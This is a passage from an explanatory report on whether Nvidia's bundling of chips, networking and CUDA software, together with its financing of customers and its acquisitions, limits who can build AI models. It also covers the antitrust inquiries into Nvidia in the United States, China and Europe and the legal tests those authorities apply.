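| Own models | Nemotron (open-weight) | Gemini (closed), Gemma (open-weight) | Nova (closed), Ergo (open-weight) | Small research models | Pangu (some open-weight) |
| How customers get the chips | Buy boards or racks, or rent from many clouds | Rent from Google, and increasingly buy whole systems | Rent from AWS, with sales of whole systems from late 2027 | Buy boards or racks, or rent | Buy systems, or rent from Huawei Cloud |
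| Large users | Most AI developers and clouds | Google, Anthropic, Meta | Amazon, Anthropic, and OpenAI from 2027 | Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic | Chinese internet and telecom companies |
| Hardware bundle compared with Nvidia's | – | Tighter | Tighter until outside sales begin | Similar in the rack, looser in the links | Similar |
| Software compared with Nvidia's | – | Looser | Looser in the choice of models, similar for custom kernels | Looser | Looser on paper |

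## Does the bundle limit which companies and researchers can build AI models?

OpenAI and Anthropic can spread their orders over several chip makers. Smaller developers usually buy or rent Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's decisions about supply, prices and financing affect which models they can build, and when.

### Who gets scarce chips

Nvidia cannot make as many accelerators as its customers want. In August 2026 Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the next fiscal year and called it a "supply-constrained outlook", according to Nvidia's transcript of the call. She also said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026). If customers want 200 units for every 100 they bought this year and Nvidia can supply 170, 15% of the orders go unfilled. The true shortage may be smaller, because customers who expect to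 wait tend to ask for more than they need.

Nvidia does not publish its rules for deciding which customers wait for chips. Huang said in early 2024 that the company allocated chips fairly and tried not to ship them to customers whose data centers weren't ready. This avoids waste but favors companies that already have land, power and buildings. The same month, Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that companies feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a rival. Ross was selling a competing chip and did not name the companies. Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that competition regulators in five jurisdictions have since asked about its "efforts to allocate supply", so firmer evidence may emerge.

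The clearest public example of a large allocation involves Amazon, which makes a rival chip, Trainium. Kress announced in August that AWS would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over about two years, according to Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript with Chinese translation. She announced at the same time that AWS would offer Nemotron models and that Amazon would use Nvidia's robotics software in its warehouses. The sale is some evidence against Ross's account, since Nvidia did not punish Amazon for developing Trainium. Kress didn't say that Amazon had to accept the models and robotics software to get the GPUs, but a customer that wants a large allocation in a shortage has a good reason to agree to such extras.

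### Prices and payment terms

At a gross margin of 75%, equipment that costs Nvidia $25 to make sells for $100. At a margin of 50%, it would sell for $50, and a developer with a fixed budget could buy twice as much. In the short run, a lower price would not increase the supply of chips, so it would mainly lengthen the queue of buyers. Over several years, factories can expand, so a lower price could greatly increase how much equipment developers can buy. Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter.

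Payment terms can also make the same list price cost some buyers more than others. According to Nvidia's filing, payment is normally due shortly after delivery, but some "investment-grade" customers, those that rating agencies consider likely to repay their debts, get between 90 days and a year. A company that borrows at 8% saves about $80 million by paying for a $1 billion order a year later. Other customers pay before delivery. Nvidia received $15.6 billion in advance payments in the first half of its fiscal year, about twice as much as a year earlier, but did not name the customers. A startup without a credit rating is unlikely to get the longer terms.

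### Stakes in customers

Nvidia held $99 billion of shares in other companies in July 2026 and had promised to invest another $25 billion. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* that it spent $58.1 billion on shares in the nine months to October 25, up from $4.95 billion in the same period a year earlier. Uberti, Mollica and Galkina (2026) count at least 293 Nvidia deals since 2023 in *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy*. One gave Nvidia a 10% stake in CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out.

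Some published totals of Nvidia's spending on corporate deals are too high. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) includes $40.6 billion of marketable securities that Nvidia bought in its previous fiscal year. That category covers bonds as well as shares, and Nvidia's later accounts show that in the first half of that year it bought $14.1 billion of debt securities and only $1.2 billion of shares.

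Nvidia has invested in most of the leading independent model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. On an earnings call in November 2025, Huang defended these investments as a way to keep the top models running on Nvidia's chips, saying "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI" (Fortune, 2025). Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, a summary of the call, lists wider use of CUDA among the investments' aims.

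Anthropic is the most informative case because it already relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips when Nvidia invested in it. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia systems. Nvidia announced that Anthropic would run on its infrastructure "for the first time", although Anthropic had said a month earlier that it used Nvidia's GPUs as well as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The deal brought Nvidia a large order but not exclusivity, and Anthropic's planned spending on Google's chips has since reached about $400 billion.

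Like Nvidia, other chip makers finance their customers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, AMD pays OpenAI and Meta in warrants, and Google guarantees other companies' rent.

### Promises to smaller cloud companies

Most startups that train models rent accelerators, often from small specialist cloud companies called neoclouds. A neocloud has to borrow heavily to buy the chips, and lenders want to know who will rent them.

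In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia began promising to rent the capacity that selected neoclouds could not sell, typically for six years. The neoclouds buy Nvidia's equipment, and they can withdraw capacity from Nvidia if they find a customer that pays more. Under some conditions, Nvidia then receives a share of the revenue.

The promise works like insurance for the lender. If a neocloud borrows $1 billion and the promise lowers its interest rate from 12% to 7%, the neocloud saves $50 million a year, which it can keep or pass on to startups as lower rents. Nvidia makes the sale and bears the loss if demand for AI computing falls.

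Nvidia's promises of this kind came to $36 billion in July. Kress put its commitments to neoclouds at $32 billion for the October quarter, according to Osmonbekov. If both figures cover the same agreements, the total probably fell because other customers rented some of the capacity, though Nvidia's own use would also reduce it.

### Following the money to OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. By early 2026 the plan had become a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

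Money from such an investment reaches Nvidia again by an indirect route:

1. Nvidia pays OpenAI $30 billion and receives shares.
2. OpenAI adds the money to its other funds and pays cloud companies for computing.
3. The cloud companies use part of that income to buy Nvidia's systems, or to repay the loans with which they bought them.
4. Nvidia records the sales as revenue and keeps about 75% as gross profit.

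Nobody outside OpenAI can trace its individual payments, but Nvidia estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words.

Suppose OpenAI spends all $30 billion on renting Nvidia-based capacity, and 60% of the rent pays for Nvidia's equipment. The rest covers buildings, power and the cloud company's profit. Nvidia gets $18 billion in revenue, of which $13.5 billion is gross profit, so the net cost of its OpenAI shares is $16.5 billion instead of $30 billion.

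But Nvidia gets this discount only if it would not have made the sales otherwise. In a shortage, it could have sold the same chips to someone else, so the shares cost it the full $30 billion. The investment then has little effect on Nvidia's total sales, but it sends $18 billion of equipment to OpenAI's suppliers instead of to other waiting buyers.

### The Ohio guarantee

In August 2026 Nvidia made a larger commitment to OpenAI, guaranteeing part of its rent and power bills, up to $105 billion in total, at a site in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia will pay only if OpenAI fails to. SB Energy, a developer of power and data center projects, is building the site, which will supply about 4.25 gigawatts to computing equipment, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. The guarantee starts in stages as SB Energy completes nine data centers, the first in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and ends early if OpenAI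 obtains a good enough credit rating.

In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI infrastructure, with limited exceptions. This condition comes closer to tying than anything else in Nvidia's published financing terms. A company with a better accelerator or network switch could not sell it to the operator of one of the world's largest planned data centers. A small rival could not match the offer, because its guarantee would be worth little to a landlord.

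Nvidia estimates Vera Rubin revenue at $40 billion per gigawatt, so filling the site once would bring in about $170 billion. At a 75% margin, the gross profit would be about $128 billion, more than the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee. If the nine stages are equal in size, each would bring in about $14 billion in gross profit against a maximum guarantee of $12 billion. Nvidia could still lose money, for instance if OpenAI failed after signing the leases but before buying the chips. Nvidia could then take over a lease or look for another tenant. OpenAI has promised to reimburse some losses, but it might not be able to if it were bankrupt.

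OpenAI also has to pay for the equipment itself, which the guarantee does not cover. Nvidia has preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others to raise more than $500 billion of outside money over time for such purchases, according to Nvidia's announcement of its July results. Nvidia may guarantee part of the equipment's resale value in some projects. Francis (2026), in *Is there an AI bubble?*, a map of deals among AI companies, warns that many headline figures are letters of intent rather than contracts. OpenAI's original deal, for example, was greatly reduced.

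### Wider access, or sales that the seller pays for?

Critics call these arrangements circular financing. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a cynic could say Nvidia was "just generating their own demand". If AI spending fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and its shares in customers would lose value. Gains on shares already made up $23.7 billion of Nvidia's $141.4 billion in profit before tax in the first half of the fiscal year, or about 17%. In the following quarter they came to $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on shares in private companies.

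Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, notes that Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 days to 60 and that its commitments and shareholdings reached a total of $581 billion. But Nvidia attributes the slower payments to longer terms for certain investment-grade customers, which are the least likely to need a seller's help. Nearly half of the $581 billion is committed to Nvidia's own suppliers and does not finance buyers.

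Nvidia's $58.1 billion of share purchases equals about 20% of its revenue for the nine months to October, which was about $294 billion. The proportion of revenue that those purchases produced is probably lower, because some of the money went to suppliers and other companies that do not buy chips. But a neocloud can borrow several dollars for each dollar of shares it sells, so a dollar from Nvidia may support more than a dollar of chip purchases.

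Nvidia defends its investments by arguing that AI laboratories and neoclouds have customers waiting but cannot get the long-term financing that Microsoft or Amazon can. Kress told analysts that the investments had limited risk because other customers could use the same machines if a partner changed its plans, according to Fortune (2026). She expected AI laboratories to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next year.

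The evidence favors Nvidia's account as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. Without its support, neoclouds would have fewer accelerators, and the startups that rent from them would have fewer alternatives to the hyperscalers. But Nvidia chooses which companies get this help, so some developers gain access to chips that others would have bought. The critics' account will become stronger if supply catches up with demand. Around 2000, the telephone equipment maker Lucent lent young telecom companies billions of dollars to buy its products, and it lost much of the money when they failed. If Nvidia has to rent more capacity from its own customers, that would be an early sign of the same problem.

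### The Groq license

In December 2025 Nvidia bought a license to Groq's chip technology and hired many of its engineers. Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* reports that the hires included Ross, the founder, and Sunny Madra, the president, and that Groq continued to operate independently. The license is non-exclusive, so Groq may license the same technology to others.

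Sources disagree about the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026) values it at about $20 billion, the figure the press reported when the companies announced the deal. Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, gives $17 billion, which matches Nvidia's accounts. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia reported that it had paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion within a year. By July it had paid about $2.9 billion of the remainder. The higher figure may include pay for the engineers who moved, which Nvidia would record separately, but neither company has explained the difference.

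Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to identifiable assets such as patents. Goodwill often reflects the value of a skilled team that already works together. Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business even though the contract was a license. The Justice Department is investigating whether the companies chose this structure to avoid antitrust review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*).

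Groq's chips run finished models, so the deal has little direct effect on who can train models. It matters more to companies that want to serve models without Nvidia's hardware. They can still use Groq's cloud service, but the people most able to design Groq's next chip now work for Nvidia. But Nvidia can manufacture and sell LPUs on a scale that Groq could not, so some developers will get faster inference. The price may also encourage investors to back other chip startups. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier, about 40% of what Nvidia paid.

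### Software startups

Nvidia has also bought several companies whose software helps customers use accelerators efficiently. In the first half of the fiscal year it spent $0.3 billion on acquisitions, compared with $42.4 billion on investments in shares. The acquisitions could still affect competition, because even a small program that works with every maker's chips makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia. What happened to the software after the purchase has varied.

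- **Run:ai**, an Israeli company, made software that divides a pool of GPUs among many users and jobs. Nvidia completed the purchase in December 2024, for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's product worked only with Nvidia's GPUs at the time, so customers with other chips lost nothing they already had. Run:ai promised to make the software open source so that others could extend it, and in 2025 Nvidia published its central part, the KAI Scheduler, under a permissive license. Other chip makers may adapt it, but they have to do the work.
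- **OctoAI** grew out of TVM, an open-source compiler for many kinds of chip, and had served models on other makers' accelerators as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia bought it in September 2024, and OctoAI closed its commercial service within weeks. TVM survived because the Apache Software Foundation, not OctoAI, controls the project.
- **SchedMD** develops Slurm, an open-source program that schedules jobs on many of the world's largest supercomputers and on clusters where companies train AI models. Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025 and promised to keep Slurm open source and neutral between chip makers.

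In these cases, open-source code protected users better than a company's independence did. OctoAI's customers had to find another service, while anyone can still use TVM. But an open license does not require Nvidia to test Slurm on AMD's chips or to accept AMD's changes quickly, and most of the people who know Slurm best now work for Nvidia.

### Nvidia's own models as competitors

Nvidia competes with some of the developers it supplies. In July 2026 its agreements to rent cloud computing totaled $29 billion, up from about $26 billion in early 2026. Nvidia said the agreements support its open models, including Nemotron, and its self-driving software, which is a more specific explanation than it gave earlier in the year. Few startups could afford anywhere near that much computing.

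Nvidia's free Nemotron models make it harder for a small company to charge for models of similar quality. The added pressure is probably modest, because Chinese companies already give away models that beat Nemotron on most tests. Mistral is in a more awkward position because it sells its own models while helping to build the base model for Nemotron 4, and Nvidia is one of its investors. The partnership gives Mistral computing it would struggle to pay for, but it also strengthens a free competitor.

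### Who has the computing capacity

Epoch AI estimates that a few American hyperscalers held more than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. This concentration is likely to last. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

About half of Nvidia's data center revenue comes from customers other than hyperscalers, according to its CFO (Estrada, 2026). In the July quarter, these customers bought $40.3 billion of equipment, while hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion. But the other customers include neoclouds, and Nvidia says hyperscalers rent from neoclouds too, so some of the equipment neoclouds buy ends up serving hyperscalers.

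OpenAI and Anthropic have trained leading models mostly on machines they don't own. Google runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic trains on TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Developers can therefore build advanced models without depending mainly on CUDA, at least if they design their own chips, as Google does, or get help from chip makers that profit from their success, as Anthropic does.

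### What university researchers can do

Universities have far less computing hardware than large AI companies. In 2024, researchers at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. Only about a tenth had access to H100s, then Nvidia's leading data center GPU, and about two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three or less out of five. The sample was small and the hardware has changed since, so the gap matters more than the exact percentages. Eight Rubin GPUs running at peak speed would take 11 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

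The same researchers got a more encouraging result when they tried to reproduce Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters that its developers had trained in three days on 64 GPUs. With efficient settings and software, four GPUs needed 18 days, which is a little over a third of the original GPU time. Free kernels and compilers make this kind of saving possible, and a university group could not write them all itself. Open-weight models help even more. Few academics could train a model the size of Nemotron 3 Super, but a small team adapted it for Welsh speakers.

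Such tools let researchers study and modify models, but not repeat the most expensive experiments. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of earlier research, Marciniak (2026) argues that universities may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their most advanced systems. Marciniak adds that donated cloud credits may steer academics toward topics that suit the donor's platform. The review collects no new data on either point. The concern about credits also applies to Nvidia's hardware grants, since students who learn on donated GPUs usually learn CUDA.

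### Bundling and the cost of capital

It is hard to tell how much high prices and switching costs limit who can build AI models, because advanced AI also takes an enormous number of chips. One gigawatt of capacity would cost roughly $55 billion, based on Nvidia's figure of $40 billion for the equipment and an assumed $15 billion for the building and power supply.

| Change | Saving | Share of the total |
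|---|---|---|
| The buyer gets the networking, a fifth of Nvidia's bill, from rivals for 30% less | $2.4 billion | 4% |
| Nvidia's gross margin falls from 75% to 50% | $20 billion | 36% |

The first row shows the direct effect of having to buy one part with another. The second shows the effect of Nvidia's power over prices, which comes partly from the bundle and partly from better chips and scarce supply. The bundle costs this buyer many billions of dollars if software that ties customers to CUDA accounts for a large part of the margin, but much less if the shortage accounts for most of it. No public evidence shows how much of the margin comes from each cause. Even with the 50% margin, the buyer would need $35 billion, which almost no startup or university can afford.

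Anthropic is a partial test of whether the bundle is what limits companies, because it has avoided depending on Nvidia and still faces very large computing costs. Its amended filing to go public listed $895 billion in commitments to buy or lease computing, according to Francis. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, when it took in $17.0 billion. Access to another maker's chips and software did not make advanced AI affordable for a company without investors who could fund spending on that scale.

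The bundle probably matters most to mid-sized developers, such as a startup that spends $30 million a year on computing. University researchers with small PyTorch projects can move them to another chip in hours, and they gain more from the free tools than they lose from the bundle. The largest developers can pay to port their software, or threaten to. A startup with its own CUDA kernels and a $30 million budget spends less than the $50 million a year at which porting paid off in the earlier example. It also probably lacks the credit rating for Nvidia's longer payment terms and is too small to get an early place in the queue. Coding agents could help mid-sized developers more than any other group by making it cheaper to port software.

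## What are competition authorities investigating, and what would they have to show?

Authorities in the United States, China and Europe are examining whether Nvidia won or kept a monopoly by shutting out rivals. High prices and scarce chips are not illegal in themselves, and under American law a company may charge a monopoly price as long as it did not win or keep the monopoly that way. China's regulator has published a preliminary finding against Nvidia. Much of the public information about the other inquiries comes from unnamed sources.

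### Three American inquiries

The broadest inquiry, by the US Justice Department, began under President Joe Biden. It covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department has not sued. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the department had subpoenaed Nvidia, but Nvidia said it had checked with the department and had not received a subpoena. Bloomberg and Nvidia may have disagreed only about whether to call a civil demand for documents a subpoena.

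The department is also looking at Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq. It opened the inquiry soon after the deal's announcement in December 2025 and has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a New York Times report that Stanciuc summarizes. Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc objects that this defends the deal's result but not its structure.

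Companies must report large mergers to the government and wait before closing, but they don't normally have to report a non-exclusive license. Under federal rules, though, if companies choose a structure to avoid reporting, the government may ignore the structure and judge the substance of the deal. Investigators would therefore want internal messages about why Nvidia chose a license. Nvidia recorded the deal in its accounts as the purchase of a business, which already helps their case. The fine for failing to report was about $53,000 a day in 2025, or less than $20 million for a full year, about 0.1% of the price. Stanciuc thinks the department probably couldn't force Nvidia to undo the deal.

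On October 28, 2026, Reuters reported, citing two people, that US Justice Department officials were asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) also describes a review running alongside the older inquiry. The department declined to comment but told Reuters that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. To stop the purchase, the department would have to persuade a federal court.

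Other Justice Department matters involve Nvidia but not competition. *Semafor: US-Justiz ermittelt auch kartellrechtlich gegen Nvidia* (Seyfferth, 2026) says Semafor reported in November that three of the department's matters could affect the company, one of them an antitrust investigation. Semafor cited two government officials, and a criminal prosecution did not seem likely, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026). Prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia about chip smuggling to China but are treating it as a witness, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). On December 6, UNN's *США проводят расследование в отношении компании Nvidia* (2026) reported that the department was examining Nvidia's business and partnerships, not possible crimes, and that the company was ready to cooperate.

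### China's finding on Mellanox

The Chinese case concerns promises that Nvidia made in 2020 to win approval for buying Mellanox. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) put Nvidia's share of the GPU market above 95% in China and above 90% worldwide, according to Caixin Global (2020). It feared that Nvidia would use this position to push Mellanox's network equipment. The European Union had cleared the same purchase without conditions, as CRN's *EU Approves Nvidia's $6.9 Billion Acquisition Of Mellanox* reported. SAMR set seven conditions, two of them secret. EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* describes the other five:

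- **Tying.** Nvidia may not force Chinese customers to buy GPUs and Mellanox equipment together.
- **Supply.** It must keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- **Interoperability.** Its GPUs must work with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox equipment must work with other companies' accelerators.
- **Open source.** Mellanox's open-source commitments for communication software remain in force.
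- **Confidentiality.** Nvidia must protect the information that other manufacturers give it.

Besides outright refusals to sell, the tying condition forbids Nvidia from hindering customers from buying either product alone, or giving those who do so worse prices, service or software features, according to 倪浩's 2024 report in the *Global Times*. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* notes that such conditions are common when China approves chip mergers.

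SAMR opened its investigation in December 2024. On September 15, 2025, it announced that Nvidia had violated both the anti-monopoly law and the 2020 decision, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). In the one-sentence statement, SAMR announced a further investigation but no penalty, PBS reported. Nvidia told Caixin at the start of the case that it "competes on merit", and said after the finding that it complied with the law in all respects.

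SAMR did not say which condition Nvidia had broken. It may have been the supply condition, because US export controls bar Nvidia from shipping many of its products to China. heise online's *China: Antitrust authority accuses Nvidia of violating merger conditions* points out that the ban covers many complete servers with their network equipment. If Nvidia broke the supply condition, the finding has little to do with bundling. Fortune (2025) reported that observers mostly saw the announcement as a signal to Washington during trade talks.

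Chinese law allows a fine of up to 10% of the previous year's revenue, according to Caixin Global (2025). When China fined the chip designer Qualcomm in 2015, it counted only Chinese sales. Nvidia's Chinese sales were about $17 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, so a fine calculated the same way could reach $1.7 billion, which is less than Nvidia's current revenue over two days.

It is unclear whether the case is still active. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce, but available reports mention no published SAMR decision closing this one. Since April 2026, Nvidia has been able to apply to have the conditions lifted. On December 2, 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said Nvidia had also agreed not to move certain technology to the United States.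 *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) reports that Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the secret conditions.

### France and the European Union

In September 2023 the French competition authority announced that it had raided a company in the graphics card business, which press reports identified as Nvidia. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the authority listed developers' dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies among its concerns. That summer Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that charges were coming. Stan still described the French inquiry as open in October 2026.

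When the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in December 2024, it found that Nvidia was probably dominant in data center GPUs. The same month, Reuters reported that the Commission had asked customers and rivals whether Nvidia required GPU buyers to buy network equipment too. Asking such questions does not oblige the Commission to bring a case, and Stan mentions no EU proceeding among Nvidia's current antitrust matters.

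### The legal tests

American courts take their main test for tying from *Jefferson Parish* (1984), a case about a hospital that made surgical patients use one firm of anesthesiologists. The Supreme Court treated a tie as automatically illegal, without proof of further harm, if a seller has market power in one product, uses it to force buyers to take a separate product, and affects a substantial volume of trade in that second product. The hospital won because 70% of patients in its area went to other hospitals, so it lacked the power to force anyone.

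A federal appeals court declined to apply this automatic rule in *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), which concerned Windows and the Internet Explorer browser. The judges reasoned that combining programs on a software platform can improve them, so the government would have to prove that the tie did more harm than good. The government then dropped the tying claim, but it still won on the monopolization claim by showing that Microsoft had protected its Windows monopoly with conduct that shut out rival browsers. In a monopolization case, the government must first prove harm to competition. If the company then offers a legitimate reason for its conduct, the government can still win by showing that the reason is false or that the harm outweighs it.

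In the EU, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. To prove illegal tying, the Commission has to show that a company is dominant in one of two separate products, does not let customers get that product without the other, and can shut out competitors as a result. The company may then try to justify the tie. EU judges generally presume dominance above a 50% market share. A tie can be illegal even when the added product is free. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004, partly for building a free media player into Windows, even though users could install another one. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue, or about $22 billion based on Nvidia's last full fiscal year.

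### Nvidia's market and its power in it

Nvidia's market share depends heavily on which chips are counted. Nvidia had about 95% of 2024 revenue if the market includes only the accelerators that Nvidia and AMD sell to other companies, but it has just over 60% of computing capacity if the market also includes the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Since a 1945 ruling on the aluminum maker Alcoa, American judges have treated 90% as a monopoly, about 60% as doubtful and 33% as too little.

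Authorities often define a market's boundary by testing a hypothetical price rise. Suppose one company sold all GPUs and raised its prices by 5%. At a 75% margin, each sale it lost would cost it 75% of the old price, and each sale it kept would bring in an extra 5%. The rise would be profitable unless the company lost more than 5/80, or 6.25%, of its sales. If hyperscalers would move more than that share of its sales to TPUs and Trainium, those chips belong in the market.

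The test can mislead when the current price is already a monopoly price, because a monopolist raises its price until any further increase would lose too many customers to be profitable. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court put du Pont's cellophane in the same market as other wrapping materials. Prosecutors would therefore argue for starting the test from a competitive price, which nobody can observe.

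The evidence of market power is fairly strong. Nvidia has kept margins of about 75% while rivals offered cheaper chips, and many customers would need years to leave CUDA. Nvidia can reply that shortages raise prices in any market and that it is expanding output about as fast as its suppliers allow, whereas a monopolist usually restricts output.

### Separate products, coercion and harm

Nvidia's market power would matter in much the same way for every possible tie. The other elements differ a good deal between products.

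| | GPUs and network equipment | GPUs and CUDA | GPUs and free models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate products | Clear between racks, doubtful inside the NVL72 | Doubtful | Clear |
| Coercion | Part of the design inside the rack, unproven elsewhere | Written into the license | No public sign |
| Harm to competition | Disputed | Plausible but hard to isolate | Little so far |

Under *Jefferson Parish*, two things are separate products if enough customers want to buy them separately. Network equipment between racks easily meets this test. In its 2019 decision on Mellanox, the European Commission described data center customers as buying GPUs from Nvidia and components from Mellanox, then an independent company. NVLink switches inside a rack are harder to classify, because Nvidia can argue that the rack is a single computer.

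CUDA is unusual because its license attaches the condition to the software. Developers get CUDA free but may use it to build only for Nvidia's GPUs, so a prosecutor could argue that Nvidia ties its GPUs to CUDA. In 1984 a federal appeals court found a similar tie illegal. The computer maker Data General had licensed its operating system only for use on its own machines. The court relied partly on the idea that a copyright confers market power, an idea that later decisions have undermined. Apple has since defended a license that restricts its Mac operating system to Apple's computers.

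Some of these restrictions do no damage. NVIDIA's license for NMX-M, a program for managing NVLink networks, permits its use only in systems with NVLink, but the program has little use elsewhere. The ban on translating compiled CUDA programs is easier to challenge, because those programs could be useful on AMD's chips and the ban makes it riskier to run them there.

Coercion is the weakest part of a networking case on the public facts. No published contract requires GPU buyers to take Nvidia's Ethernet or InfiniBand switches, and large customers install their own network cards. Nvidia said in 2024 that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them. It also licenses NVLink to other chip designers, although one of them, Marvell (2026), announced its partnership together with a $2 billion investment from Nvidia. The case would be stronger if buyers testified that Nvidia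 delayed their chips or raised their prices for choosing another network. The Justice Department's questions about pressure suggest that it is looking for such testimony.

The condition on OpenAI's planned Ohio site is better documented, but it is exclusive dealing, not an ordinary tie. American courts usually ask whether such contracts close off a large part of the market to rivals, often around 40%. If OpenAI bought the site's $170 billion of equipment over four years, its annual purchases would equal about 10% of Nvidia's current annual data center revenue, and a smaller share of all accelerator sales. A court would probably uphold one such contract but might not uphold a series of them.

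Nvidia's free models would be the hardest basis for a case. Customers can run its Nemotron models on other makers' chips and can buy its GPUs without them. A rival model developer could complain that Nvidia sells below cost, but in the United States the rival would also have to show that Nvidia could later recover its losses through higher prices. Free Chinese models make that recovery unlikely.

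Harm would be difficult to prove whichever product a case concerned. AMD's small market share could result from foreclosure, but it could also result from AMD's software being worse for reasons unrelated to Nvidia's conduct. An authority would need to isolate the effect of that conduct, for instance by finding customers who had tested a rival system, preferred it, and stayed with Nvidia because of a contract term. Economic models of tying describe how rivals can lose scale, but they cannot establish that this happened here.

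Proving that a company's conduct could shut out rivals can be difficult, as the European Commission found in its case against Intel. In 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion, largely for giving rebates to computer makers that bought nearly all their processors from the company. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and a higher court upheld that decision in 2024, because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient rival.

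### Intel's compilers

A different Intel case is closer to the dispute over CUDA. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Intel in December 2009, partly over its compiler. Programs built with the compiler checked who had made the processor and often ran slower code on AMD's chips, even when those chips could run the faster version. The FTC alleged that Intel misled developers into blaming AMD's hardware.

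Intel settled in August 2010 without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. It had to tell customers that its compilers might not optimize equally well for other companies' processors, and to provide $10 million for developers who wanted to recompile their programs with other tools. It also agreed not to punish computer makers for buying from competitors and not to change designs solely to harm rivals' products. The settlement required Intel to keep supporting PCI Express, the standard connection between CPUs and GPUs, for six years, which benefited Nvidia.

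Unlike Intel with its compiler, Nvidia is open about making CUDA for its own chips. The *Microsoft* judges drew the same distinction. They allowed Microsoft to make a version of Java that ran faster on Windows and was incompatible with its rival's, but condemned the company for misleading developers into writing programs that ran only on Windows. The Intel settlement would be a closer match if Nvidia quietly slowed AMD's chips through software that both companies' customers use, such as Slurm or, after the purchase, Hugging Face's Transformers library.

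### The Arm purchase

Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry, for $40 billion. CMA (2021), a report by Britain's competition regulator, found that the combined company could harm Nvidia's rivals by restricting their access to Arm's designs and making related products work together less well. The regulator considered Nvidia's promises about its future behavior inadequate. In December 2021 the FTC voted unanimously to sue, and authorities in the EU, South Korea, Japan and China had also been investigating, according to Skadden (2021). Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022.

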